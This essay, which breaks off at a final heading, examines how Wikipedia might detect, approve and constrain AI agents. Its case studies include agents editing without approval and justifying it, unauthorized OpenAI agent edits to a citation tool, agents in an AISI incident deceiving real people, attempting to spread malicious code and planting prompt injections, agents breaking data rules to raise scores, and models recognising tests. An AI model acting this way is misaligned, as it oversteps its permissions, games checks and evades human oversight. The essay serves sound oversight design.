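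Reuters' *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) states the connection more firmly in places, describing an incident involving the agents that "resulted in" the outage. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company was working with the Foundation to analyse the activity. He added that OpenAI's own review had not yet verified whether its agents were directly responsible for the outage, according to Mint's *OpenAI bots made millions of Wikipedia requests, may have contributed to outage*, which cites The Verge. It remains unclear whether all of this traffic came from OpenAI and whether it caused the failure.

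The Foundation notes that nobody sought approval for any of these agents. How far this broke the rules depends on the activity and the site. English Wikipedia exempts sandbox tests from approval only if the edits are very few and infrequent. The Foundation doesn't give the number of edits or name the wikis, and other wikis can set their own rules, so some of the sandbox edits might have been allowed. The changes to the citation tool are much harder to excuse, because they weren't confined to a test page and seem to have had a purpose that no community would approve.

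Bot approval is even less relevant to the traffic. English Wikipedia requires approval for bots that take logged actions, such as editing pages, uploading files or creating accounts, and a program that only reads pages takes none. The bot policy does forbid bots from downloading large parts of Wikipedia one page at a time instead of using database dumps, but most of the crawling was on other sites.

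This traffic was also difficult to pick out. Automated programs already accounted for 65% of the most resource-consuming traffic on the Foundation's projects, and the Foundation reported in 2025 that a surge in bot activity had raised its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024. Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* reports that Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, wrote the statement. She was concerned about the effort needed to investigate the activity and identify who was behind it. She asked AI companies to at least run their systems in a way that lets site owners easily identify them and choose how those systems interact with a site.

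### Why speed and volume didn't give the agents away

Editors had begun discussing agents on the Village Pump, Wikipedia's general forum, in mid-February, a few weeks before TomWikiAssist appeared. The thread, titled "AI agents are coming - what's the current state of protection?", had more than 140 comments from over 36 people by the time The Wikipedian wrote about it.

Some editors thought the section on bot-like editing already covered agents. They could cite its wording, which concerns edits that go against consensus or contain errors an attentive person wouldn't make, whatever technology produced them.

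Others objected that an agent can keep to a human pace. An agent that saved one edit every half hour would never look fast, and nobody reading a single article's history would see anything odd. It would make 336 edits in a week, which might count as large-scale, but an editor would have to suspect the account and look through its contributions to find out.

The first group was right that Wikipedia's rules covered agents, but the section on bot-like editing was a poor choice because it is meant for human editors, and the agents were bots whose editing resembled a person's. The approval requirement fits better because it applies at any speed. A bot needs approval to make even one logged action, except in limited tests or on its operator's own pages. Chaotic Enby enforced this requirement against TomWikiAssist.

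The second group was right that this doesn't help anyone find an agent. Under the policy, an account is a bot if a person doesn't decide on each edit. A computer can easily count an account's edits per minute, but the edit history doesn't show whether a person decided on each one. Editors have to infer this from other clues, such as an account being active around the clock or never answering questions. An operator can remove these clues by limiting the agent's hours and letting it reply.

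Wikipedia's other usual warning signs were no more useful. TomWikiAssist created only a handful of articles, well below the 25 or 50 that editors had suggested as the threshold for mass creation. Bot account names normally end in "Bot", but this depends on the operator's cooperation. The review of new articles did work, and quickly, but most edits to existing articles get no comparable review.

The known cases are probably not typical of agents on Wikipedia, because they are the ones people found. TomWikiAssist identified itself as soon as editors raised the issue. HermeneuticMind drew attention by ignoring warnings. The Foundation found the edits it attributes to OpenAI after agents had caused trouble on other sites. One participant in the Village Pump discussion was willing to bet that anyone there could build an agent that edited Wikipedia undetected. If that is right, we can't estimate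 the number of undisclosed agents from the few that editors caught.

The rules may also encourage operators not to disclose their agents. Administrators can block an agent that identifies itself on that basis alone, but if it doesn't, editors have to build a case from its writing and behaviour. An honest operator can avoid a block by applying for approval first, but after March 2026 an operator whose agent writes articles has little reason to apply, since the guideline prohibits the text anyway.

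These cases are better evidence of how easily an agent can edit without approval than of how much harm it will do. They do not show that agents had done great damage by then, although one editor in the discussion predicted that agents would destroy Wikipedia and said it was already happening. The Wikipedian thought that TomWikiAssist had caused much more drama on its talk page than harm to the encyclopedia, and the Foundation found no misleading edits by OpenAI's agents on pages that general readers see.

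### Can the writing reveal an agent?

Editors often judge the text because an account's behaviour doesn't reliably show whether an agent is editing. WikiProject AI Cleanup, which volunteers started in 2023, maintains a guide to the typical signs of AI writing, some of which involve formatting. Wiki Education is an organisation that trains people to edit Wikipedia. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how, in the first half of 2025, staff noticed more and more articles with bold words or bulleted lists in odd places. Signs like these are easy to spot, but an operator can remove them just as easily by giving an agent the guide and telling it to avoid everything listed.

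Wiki Education also tried Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a language model wrote a piece of text. Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles (about 5.8%) that people in Wiki Education's programmes had created since 2022, according to hapticpaper's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026).

This figure covers only participants in the programmes, who have training and staff support. It isn't an estimate for Wikipedia as a whole, because other people who create articles may use AI more or less often. The figure is also an average over several years, including most of 2022, when few people had access to a capable chatbot, so the share among recent articles may well be higher.

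AI detectors make mistakes, too. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human writing (a rate chosen only for illustration), it would flag about 30 of these articles even if people had written them all. It could also miss AI text that somebody had heavily edited.

The flagged articles showed why a neat list of references isn't much reassurance. Wiki Education found few invented sources. More often, an article made a plausible claim and cited a real source that didn't support it. Staff spent a good deal of time moving some articles back to sandboxes, cutting others to a few lines and recommending some for deletion. On its blog, TomWikiAssist defended its articles by saying they cited verifiable sources, but many of the bad articles that Wiki Education had to clean up also cited verifiable sources.

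Even a perfect detector of AI text could not distinguish an article that an agent had posted unattended from one that a student had copied from a chatbot. The March guideline prohibits the text in both cases, but only the agent is also an unapproved bot under the bot policy. A detector would also have been of little use for the edits that the Foundation attributed to OpenAI, since the most worrying of them changed a tool's settings and contained no article text.

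## Can a general-purpose agent be approved task by task?

In April 2024 an editor called Butlerblog applied to run a bot that would correct the formatting of release dates in articles about films. The application, on Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval*, follows a standard form. Butlerblog named the software, promised to supervise the run, and estimated it would affect 37,732 pages. The bot would apply one template to one field of the fact box in each article.

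Task-by-task approval suits a scripted bot because its code limits it to the scope stated in the request. For example, code that reformats a date in one field can't rewrite a plot summary.

Even a scripted bot can have effects that its approval request doesn't mention. On Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group talk page, an editor warned that a bot without a Wikidata account may break articles' links to other languages when it moves them to new titles. The editor pointed to a discussion of 5,000 articles about television seasons that had become disconnected after page moves. But people can trace such a problem to the missing account and fix it.

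An agent's instructions can repeat its request word for word and still not confine it. The March 2026 guideline on AI text warns that language models "can go beyond what is asked of them", as Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* quotes it. TomWikiAssist shows another way for this to happen. When editors asked about its missing approval, the agent described its decision to carry on as a plausible interpretation of the rules, according to IBTimes UK. An instruction to repair only dead links leaves room for interpretation too. (Is a link dead if the page still loads but the article has moved behind a paywall?)

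An agent's permissions limit it to the actions that its software and the site allow. *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), from the chat network Libera.Chat, restates the network's rule that staff should assume a language model is "capable of spuriously taking any action its harness allows it to take", where the harness is the software around the model. Under this rule, staff should treat an agent that can delete messages as one that might delete them, whatever its operator told it.

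### Task, permissions or configuration

A wiki could approve an agent's task, its permissions or its whole configuration.

Approving a task establishes that editors want the work done. It doesn't stop an agent from doing something else, but it gives administrators a clear reason to block one that does. It takes reviewers little time, since they only have to read a description and check for consensus. A new goal should require a new request, as it does now, although this is harder to enforce with an agent because its operator can give it a new goal by typing a sentence.

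Approving a set of permissions limits the damage an agent can do. If its account can't create pages, the agent won't create any, however badly it misreads its instructions. The possible damage may still be large, since permission to edit any article is also permission to blank any article. Reviewers therefore have to consider the worst use of each permission and what the permissions allow in combination. An agent that can read any website and edit any article could copy a false claim from a website into an article. Adding a tool, extending access to another part of the wiki or increasing the agent's speed should require a new request.

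Wikipedia's bot policy already requires closer review of bots with administrator rights. The community must discuss such a bot's task before the usual approval request, and a technical review follows. The operator must also be an administrator. Where practical, the bot first runs "dry", without the rights it needs to act, so that reviewers can see what it would have done. Under the policy, operators should also watch these bots closely after code updates, because they can do much more damage than ordinary bots.

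Approving an agent's whole configuration, meaning its model, instructions, tools and permissions, is the only way to ensure that the agent that editors tested is the one that later runs. Otherwise, an operator could test one model and then switch to a cheaper one. But this option would take reviewers the most work, because they would have to examine all four parts together. They also couldn't easily check that the operator was keeping to the approved configuration, because Wikipedia's servers receive the finished edit but not the name of the model that produced it.

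A strict reading of configuration approval would also require a new request whenever an operator corrected a typo in the instructions. Wikipedia's bot policy avoids this problem for scripts by allowing small changes and calling for some discussion of larger ones. This approach works less well for agents, because a small change in wording can have a large effect. For example, adding "and fix any other problems you notice" to an agent's instructions removes most of the limits on its task.

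The permission set is probably the best basis for approval, because it is the only one of the three that still limits the agent when the model makes a mistake. Editors also need to agree on the task. The operator should publish the rest of the configuration and announce changes to it, and the Bot Approvals Group could then decide which changes need another trial. This would be more work than approving a script, but less than treating every reworded instruction as a new bot.

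### When the vendor changes the model

A script stays the same until somebody changes its code or something it depends on. Most agent operators rent access to a company's model over the internet, so the company can change an important part of the agent without the operator doing anything.

The model behind an agent can change in two ways. Vendors often offer a model under a general name that points to whichever version is current. OpenAI, for example, has offered "gpt-4o" as a general name and "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" as a fixed version. An operator who uses the general name may get a different model with no change to the agent's code. Using the fixed version avoids this until the vendor retires it, and then the agent either stops working or moves to another model.

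A newer model is often better on average but can still be worse at the approved job. It might, for example, follow instructions about citations less literally or be quicker to correct other things on the page. A supervised trial of the old version gives editors no direct evidence about the new one.

Wikipedia's bot policy has no mechanism for detecting a change of model. Approvals expire only after long inactivity, so an agent that edited every day could use several models in succession under the same approval.

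Requiring a full request for each new version would catch it but might overwhelm the volunteers. If a wiki had 40 approved agents and vendors retired each model after a year, they would have 40 extra requests a year even if no operator wanted to change anything. A more practical rule would have each approval name a fixed model version and pause when that version is retired. The operator would then run a short new trial with the replacement, while the task and permissions stayed approved. For most maintenance work, such as repairing links that have been dead for years, a two-week pause would do little harm.

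Operators can download an open-weight model, one that its developer has published, and run it on their own computers so that nobody else can change or retire their copy. They would have to pay for suitable hardware, and the best open-weight model may be weaker than the best one for rent.

### A request to repair dead links

Suppose an editor wants to repair dead links in citations. When a cited web page disappears, readers can no longer check the source. Editors usually fix this by adding a link to a copy saved by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that stores old versions of web pages.

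A script can do most of this. It can request each page and check whether the server returns a "not found" error. But some sites return a normal page saying the article is gone, or redirect to the home page, and a simple script will count these links as working. The Archive's saved copy may also be unusable if it contains only an error message or a request to accept cookies. An agent could read both pages and notice these problems, which is a reasonable argument for using one.

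The table shows how an operator might write the request for each program. The numbers are only examples.

| Part of the request | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Add a saved copy to any citation whose link returns "not found" on three different days | Add a saved copy to any citation whose source is no longer at its address, after checking that the copy shows the source |
| Namespaces | Articles only | Articles only, with no new pages |
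| Edit rate | 10 a minute | 1 a minute and no more than 200 a day |
| Tools | Whatever the published code uses | Read an article, open a cited link, list saved copies, and attach one copy to one citation |
| Program | Published code | Published code and instructions, with one fixed model version |
| Needs a new request | Any other kind of repair | Any other kind of repair, a new tool, another namespace or a higher rate |
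| Needs a new trial | A major rewrite of the code | A new model version, or new instructions that affect which copies it chooses |

(A namespace is one of the sections that divide a wiki's pages by purpose, such as articles, discussion pages and user pages.)

The most important entry for the agent is the last of its four tools, which edits articles. The agent supplies the name of an article, the number of a citation and the date of a saved copy, and ordinary code makes the change. The agent has no tool for saving arbitrary text. The address of a copy at the Internet Archive normally contains the original address, so the code can confirm that the copy comes from the page the article cites. The model can choose only which copy to use, or leave the citation alone.

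Restricting an agent's tools also protects against hostile text. Someone who buys an expired web address could fill the page with instructions aimed at AI agents, such as an order to advertise a product. An agent that tried to follow them would have no tool for writing the advertisement.

The agent could still attach the wrong copy of a page. If a government page listed a town's population as 4,000 in 2015 and 5,000 in 2019, and the article gives the 2015 figure, the 2019 copy will appear to contradict it. The permissions limit the kind of mistake the agent can make, and they include a daily cap that limits the number. If nobody looked at the edits for a week, the agent could attach at most 1,400 bad copies.

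Editors would still have to decide whether to accept those mistakes. Whether a saved page shows the right source depends on context, and the operator couldn't prove that the agent would always judge this correctly. Approval would therefore depend on whether the error rate was acceptable, much as it does for ClueBot NG.

The narrower version rules out some useful repairs. If a publisher has moved an article to a new address on its own site, for example, an agent could search for it there and replace the link. But the operator would then have to let the agent add addresses other than those of saved copies of the original page, and the simple check on the address would no longer work.

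### Enforcing the limits on the server

In this example, most of the limits are in the operator's software. The operator could remove them or make a mistake in the code, and other editors might not find out until they saw a strange edit. Wikipedia's servers can enforce some of these limits independently.

One way to limit an agent to an approved task is to give it an access token, a credential that lets a program use an account without its password. The account holder chooses which of the account's rights to include. A token for the link-repair agent could let it edit existing pages but not create, move or upload anything. Code-hosting sites also use limited tokens. For bots that edit at other people's request, Wikipedia's bot policy already recommends OAuth, a standard for granting this kind of access, so that each edit comes from the requester's account.

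A token of this kind is too coarse to enforce the whole request. It might allow the agent to edit any unprotected page on the wiki, including discussion pages. Edit filters are rules that the server checks before it saves an edit, and they can be more specific because they can take account of the editor, the page's namespace and the text added or removed. A filter for this agent could reject every edit outside articles and every edit that adds a link to a site other than the Internet Archive. It could also limit how often the agent edits.

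Filters also have drawbacks. The volunteers who maintain them would have to write and test one for the agent. The server also runs its filters on other people's edits, so separate sets for several hundred agents could become a burden. And because filters work by matching patterns, they can establish that a link leads to the Internet Archive, but not that the page there supports the sentence in the article.

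Diff's *Tech News 2026* (2026) reports that since November 2026 administrators have also been able to block an account from creating pages in chosen namespaces while still letting it edit existing ones. The block is meant for people who repeatedly create unsuitable pages but otherwise edit well. Administrators could also use it to hold an approved agent to the "no new pages" part of its request, and the block would still apply if the operator issued the agent a broader token.

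All of these limits depend on the agent using the right account. If its login expired and the software kept editing, the edits might come from a network address, and the account's filter wouldn't apply to them. The bot policy requires new bots to use assertion, which tells the server to reject an edit if the bot isn't logged in. The assertion should be in the code that saves the edit, so that the model can't leave it out.

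### What happened when a bot got a broad approval

Instead of requiring this much detail, a wiki can approve a wide range of work at once and trust the operator. English Wikipedia did this with a script called MalnadachBot, which led to a long argument.

MalnadachBot fixed lint errors, which are mistakes or outdated code in a page's markup that Wikipedia's software detects and lists. Wikipedia's *Village pump (policy)/Archive 179* (2023) contains a history of the bot that the editor ScottyWong wrote on 7 February 2023 to open a request for comment, a formal public discussion where editors state their positions. The account isn't neutral, since ScottyWong wanted the bot to stop its most common kind of edit, and another participant complained of "lots of inaccuracies" in the opening statement.

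According to ScottyWong, each of the bot's first 11 tasks covered a specific type of error. For task 12, the operator asked to fix one more type, an outdated tag for typewriter-style text. The Bot Approvals Group member who handled the request widened it to cover all lint errors on Wikipedia and gave it speedy approval, which skips the trial. Over the next year, the bot made millions of edits and became one of the most active accounts in Wikipedia's history.

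Many of the edits replaced an old tag that sets the colour or style of text. People had often used it in their signatures, so the bot was editing discussions that were sometimes more than ten years old. Browsers still displayed the old tag correctly, so readers saw no difference. But the edits appeared in people's watchlists, and many editors complained.

The bot's supporters also had good arguments. The tag had been officially obsolete since 2014, so browser makers were free to stop supporting it. If they did, a signature in white text on a black background could become unreadable. One supporter also argued that the edits cleared pages from the software's maintenance lists, which is useful work under the bot policy even when readers can't see the result. An opponent replied that it would be easier to stop the software from listing these tags in old discussions.

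Some participants couldn't tell what they were voting on. The question in the request was whether outdated tags counted as "egregiously invalid" code, but the answer was to be treated as a decision on whether the bot could continue. One editor voted "Support & Oppose" and admitted not understanding which was which.

The problem was that one reviewer quickly approved work that many other people cared about, and the wider discussion came a year later. The bot policy warns that consensus among a few people on a quiet page has often led to controversy once more people hear about it. Unpredictability was not the cause, because an editor who knew the list of lint errors could have worked out what the bot would do.

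A similarly broad approval for an agent would be riskier. Lint errors belong to a fixed list of types, so editors could in principle have objected to the signature edits while accepting the others. Nobody could list the types of edit that an agent approved to "improve citations" might make, so editors would find out what the approval covered by watching what the agent did.

A bot's approval can also cover too many sites. KiranBOT's operator had approval for a task on English Wikipedia but still had to apply separately to run it on other wikis. Such global requests stay open for at least two weeks, according to Wikimedia's *Steward requests/Bot status*. An agent's token should likewise work only on the wiki that approved the agent, since the same login can otherwise give it access to many others.

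### Are there any precedents for language-model bots?

There is no known decision on a request to run a bot on English Wikipedia that calls a language model. One may well exist, because the archive is large and a request could mention a model only in passing. The film-date request of April 2024 was for an ordinary script.

Research on past bot requests gives some idea of how reviewers might approach a request for an agent. Zheng, Chen and Mai used language models to identify the themes in 2,155 English Wikipedia bot requests. They grouped the ten themes they found into technology, users' experience and the site's governance, and technology mattered most in the decisions. This would be awkward for an agent's operator, because the technical side of a script is usually the easiest part to explain, while an agent includes a model whose behaviour nobody can predict from its code.

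Wikidata's editors have also turned down useful bots over technical questions. *Approving Automation* (2020) examined all 683 bot requests there from October 2012 to July 2018, most of them for adding data from internal sources such as Wikipedia. Some requests failed even though editors urgently needed the bot, because they couldn't agree on how it should work. These requests predate language-model agents, but they suggest that editors can agree on a task and still disagree about the program that would do it.

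### Jimmy Wales's objection

Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales told AFP in London on 22 June 2026 that Wikipedia would not let AI edit articles directly "because you can't really trust it enough", according to The Straits Times' *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*. His main concern was hallucination, in which a model presents made-up information as fact. He thought newer models did this less but that the problem was still "very, very bad".

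Wikipedia's editors make its rules on bots. Jimmy Wales sits on the Wikimedia Foundation's board, and his refusal of automated editing was not a new rule, though some coverage treated it as one. Comănescu (2026), in *Wikipedia blochează roboții AI. Jimmy Wales refuză editarea automată a articolelor*, wrote that Wikipedia had decided to take a drastic position. In August 2025, editors had rejected Wales's own proposal to use AI in reviewing, after ChatGPT misidentified Wikipedia's policies and suggested sources that didn't exist, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025).

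The Wikimedia Foundation has left more room for approval. In an October 2026 bulletin, it described what OpenAI's agents had done as "unauthorized bot activities", which puts agents in the same category as other bots. In its statement on the incidents, it said that Wikipedia's policies allow bots to edit if they disclose themselves and the community approves them. But in the same statement, Selena Deckelmann wrote that agents pose "challenges that no one has solutions for", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026).

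Wales's objection is convincing for agents that write article text, which the March guideline already prohibits. It is weaker for the link-repair agent, which writes no sentences and can't invent an address because ordinary code checks that the saved copy exists. That agent can still misjudge a source, so trust is still a question, but editors can measure how often it is wrong and compare that with the benefit. A blanket refusal would be simpler and would spare volunteers from reviewing requests as detailed as the one above. If few operators wanted to run such narrow agents, the benefit might not justify the effort of reviewing them.

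Wales suggested that agents could be useful without editing articles, by alerting editors to news they would otherwise miss. Comănescu reports his example, the death of a 97-year-old biology professor whom the media no longer covered. Such an agent would need permission only to read the news and post to a single page. If that page were in its operator's own user space, the bot policy wouldn't require approval, as long as the agent wasn't otherwise disruptive. A false report would waste some of an editor's time, but it would reach the encyclopedia only if the editor believed it.

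## What can a trial run show about a nondeterministic agent?

Reviewers can learn a lot about a script from 50 trial edits, because the same code will later run on similar pages. Suppose a script like Butlerblog's film-date bot damaged any date that had a footnote attached. If one film article in ten had such a footnote, a trial on 50 random articles would almost certainly include at least one, and the damage would look the same each time. The operator could correct the code and run it again on the same pages. If the fault was gone, it would not return unless somebody changed the code.

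A trial can still miss a script's rarer faults. If only one article in 1,000 had the footnote, a random sample of 50 would miss it about 95% of the time. But reviewers may also have the script's code and a list of its planned edits to all 37,732 pages. They can learn less about an agent from its code or a list of planned edits, so they have to rely more on the trial.

### What a clean trial proves

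Suppose each of an agent's edits independently has the same probability, p, of being bad. The chance that it makes n edits without an error is (1 − p)^n. If p were 10%, the chance of 50 clean edits would be about half a percent, so a trial of 50 clean edits would be good evidence that the true rate is below 10%.

Statisticians often use a 5% chance as the cutoff. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were higher, fewer than one trial in 20 would be free of errors. The bound is close to 3/n except in very small trials. The last column of the table applies it to a job the size of the film-date run.

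| Edits without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Bad edits in 37,732 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | about 2,190 |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 380 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 110 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | about 40 |

An agent that makes 50 clean edits may have an error rate far below the upper bound of 5.8%, but the trial is too short to show it. One bad edit among the 50 would raise the bound to about 9.1%.

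The calculation assumes that the trial pages are a random sample of the pages the agent will edit later, that errors are independent, that reviewers notice every mistake, and that the agent stays the same. A change of model breaks the last assumption, and the others are also doubtful.

An agent's mistakes may come in groups. If it misunderstands how one newspaper's website marks corrections, it may get every citation to that newspaper wrong. Fifty trial edits involving only five newspapers might then provide little more evidence than five independent edits, and five edits without errors would be consistent with an error rate of up to 45%.

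Reviewers can also miss mistakes, especially the kind Wiki Education's staff kept finding, where a real source doesn't support the sentence that cites it. If reviewers catch only half of an agent's bad edits, its true error rate could still be as high as about 11.6% after 50 edits that looked clean.

Repeating failed trials also gives a faulty agent more chances to pass by luck. Wikipedia's bot policy allows trials to be extended, which makes sense for a script because the operator fixes the code and the next trial tests the fix. An agent's operator might only reword the instructions, which might not reduce errors. An agent that makes errors in 5.8% of its edits has a 5% chance of passing a 50-edit trial by making none. If the rewording made no difference, the agent would have a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such trials. Reviewers should therefore consider the failed trials as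 well as the successful one.

### How much agents vary between runs

Several studies in 2026 measured how often an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, used OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop software. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% of them all ten times. It solved the other 42% or so in some attempts but not others, so a single attempt at one of those tasks could have either succeeded or failed.

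In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran a much larger experiment on 500 software problems. They combined three models with two versions of the surrounding software and ran each combination ten times at each of two settings, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The same agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of problems solved. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt, but only 15.5% on every one of five attempts.

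Half of these runs used a temperature of zero, which turns off the random choice of text, but the agents still produced different text from run to run. A model's servers process many requests together, and the grouping can slightly change the rounding in their calculations, which occasionally changes a word. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then went on to different solutions.

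Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried giving agents a fixed plan, but this didn't consistently help. Rewriting the tasks to spell out what counted as success worked better, raising the share that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three attempts from 45.4% to 57.6%. This is a good reason for a wiki to keep asking operators for precise requests.

Newer agents may be more consistent. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. It fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. But it didn't always take the same route. It cleaned up a list of film titles correctly in all five runs, using between two and seven groups of actions.

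The comparison with the GPT-5 agent is rough, because the two studies used different software, numbers of attempts and selections of tasks. An agent that scores about 91%, as Astra did, also has less room to vary than one that scores 60%. But Astra's result shows that an agent can be consistent enough for a trial to be informative. A trial easily finds failures like the six tasks that Astra never fully solved, because they occur on every attempt.

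The evidence across many models is less encouraging. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 research and general-assistance tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, five times each. The researchers scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to do a task.

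These figures are not error rates for wiki edits. Many of the tasks were much longer and harder than attaching a saved copy to a dead link, and an agent that fails one may stop without damaging anything.

An agent's average score can also stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a test of coding agents in which a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, attempted the same 32 scenarios five times. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16, yet its overall score barely moved between runs. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up programs, average scores typically varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points from one round to the next, while an agent's score on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2.

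Reviewers can estimate an agent's error rate from a sample if that rate stays steady on average, even though they can't predict which pages it will get wrong. But they learn little from correcting one bad edit about whether the agent would repeat the mistake on that page. An operator could investigate this before the trial by running the agent five times on each of 50 pages without saving, then showing reviewers the pages where the proposed edits differed. The 250 results would not be independent, since they would cover only 50 pages.

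### Failures that a short trial usually misses

An agent could pass many trials before showing a rare failure. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times under the same conditions. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent's program broke the rules on how it could use the data, for example by training on records meant only for checking its work. At that rate, five independent runs would include no violation about 85% of the time.

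Those ten runs included the seven highest scores in the experiment. Anyone who judged the programs by their results alone would have picked one that broke the rules. A wiki trial could go wrong in the same way if an agent added a citation that looked excellent without opening the source.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed a more serious example in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that it ran 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations, including deception and attempts to spread malicious code. AISI's investigation found no real-world harm from these actions.

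Ten runs in 122 is about 8.2%. If the runs had been alike and independent, a five-run trial would have shown no such behaviour about 65% of the time. A trial would have needed 36 runs to have a 95% chance of showing it at least once.

The behaviour's frequency varied by model, though. Of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued, 17 came from 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 44 runs with other models produced none. At the Mythos rate, 13 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. At the Sol rate, it would take 104 runs, and a trial of five would miss it 87% of the time. A trial with one model is therefore weak evidence about an agent that uses another, even if both have the same task and tools.

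The runs were not independent either. One agent left material online for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used it. Some runs also had a faulty prompt, which led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. AISI doesn't think the faulty prompt fully explains what happened, because agents acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

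The 8.2% figure can't be used as a forecast for wiki agents, because AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access and switched off the safety filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. But later runs depended on earlier ones, which matters for wikis because every agent can read what other agents have written. An agent that behaves well during its trial might behave differently a month later, when the pages it reads contain other agents' notes.

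Counting bad edits also gives a misplaced link the same weight as an attempt to deceive another editor. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but severe ones. A wiki's editors could similarly agree that some actions end a trial immediately, however good the other edits are.

### Pages that weren't in the trial

An agent that has practised on one kind of page may do worse on another. In the flight-delay experiment, the agents worked with data from 2005 and 2006. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tried the finished programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement remained. The experiment measured the programs the agents wrote, so it is only indirect evidence about how agents handle unfamiliar pages. But it shows that testing an agent's work on familiar material can overstate the work's value.

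Even changes that make no difference to the task can affect an agent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed how the desktop looked but not how it worked. The share of tasks that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three attempts fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. Another model, Kimi 2.5, was hardly affected, though it was already inconsistent.

Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well when tools failed or returned information in a different format, but many had more trouble when instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. On a wiki, the instructions normally stay the same and the pages change, so agents may be somewhat more dependable there than in the rewording tests. But a trial on chemistry articles would still be weak evidence for letting an agent edit biographies, so the safest approach is to choose trial pages at random from the whole job and add extra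 pages of any unusual kind, such as articles with sources in several languages.

Prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in text that an agent will read, is a harder problem because nobody can randomly sample attacks that people haven't written yet. AISI reports that one of the agents in its incident planted such instructions for other automated systems to find. If none of the pages in a trial contained an attack, even 3,000 clean edits would show almost nothing about how the agent responds to one. Once the agent is running, attackers can also study its public edits and keep trying new attacks until one works.

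Reviewers can put hostile instructions on sandbox pages and see whether the agent obeys them. If it does, that is a strong reason to reject the request. The test covers only the attacks that the reviewers thought of, so restrictions on the agent's tools have to provide most of the protection.

### Does an agent behave differently in a test?

Language models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in ordinary use, then asked 12 models to tell them apart. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Among models from the same company, newer ones did better.

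The study measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, but it didn't examine whether they then acted differently. Li and colleagues point out that a model that recognises a test might behave well because somebody is watching, or badly because it treats the situation as a simulation with no real consequences.

Studies have had mixed results on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to mention being in a test. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed such remarks in the reasoning of several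 open-weight models and found at most a small effect on the models' answers.

Both findings may be right. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so deleting any mention of the test might leave the recognition in place. Adjusting the model's internal workings might change that recognition, but it might also change something else. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Nayan and colleagues, which found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, so a model that is good at one may be poor at another.

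Some professional testers already treat this as a practical problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one advanced model because the model so often mentioned being in a test that the results seemed unreliable. AISI couldn't be certain when the agents in its incident understood that they were acting in the real world.

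A trial on live Wikipedia pages should be harder for the agent to recognise than a laboratory test, because the agent will use the same pages and tools afterwards. The operator can keep the word "trial" out of the instructions, but the request for approval is public, and an agent that can read discussion pages might come across it. The operator also knows about the trial, and could supervise the agent more closely than usual or pay for a better model until it ends. Random checks after approval would help with these problems, as long as neither the agent nor the operator knows which edits people will check.

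### Approval in stages

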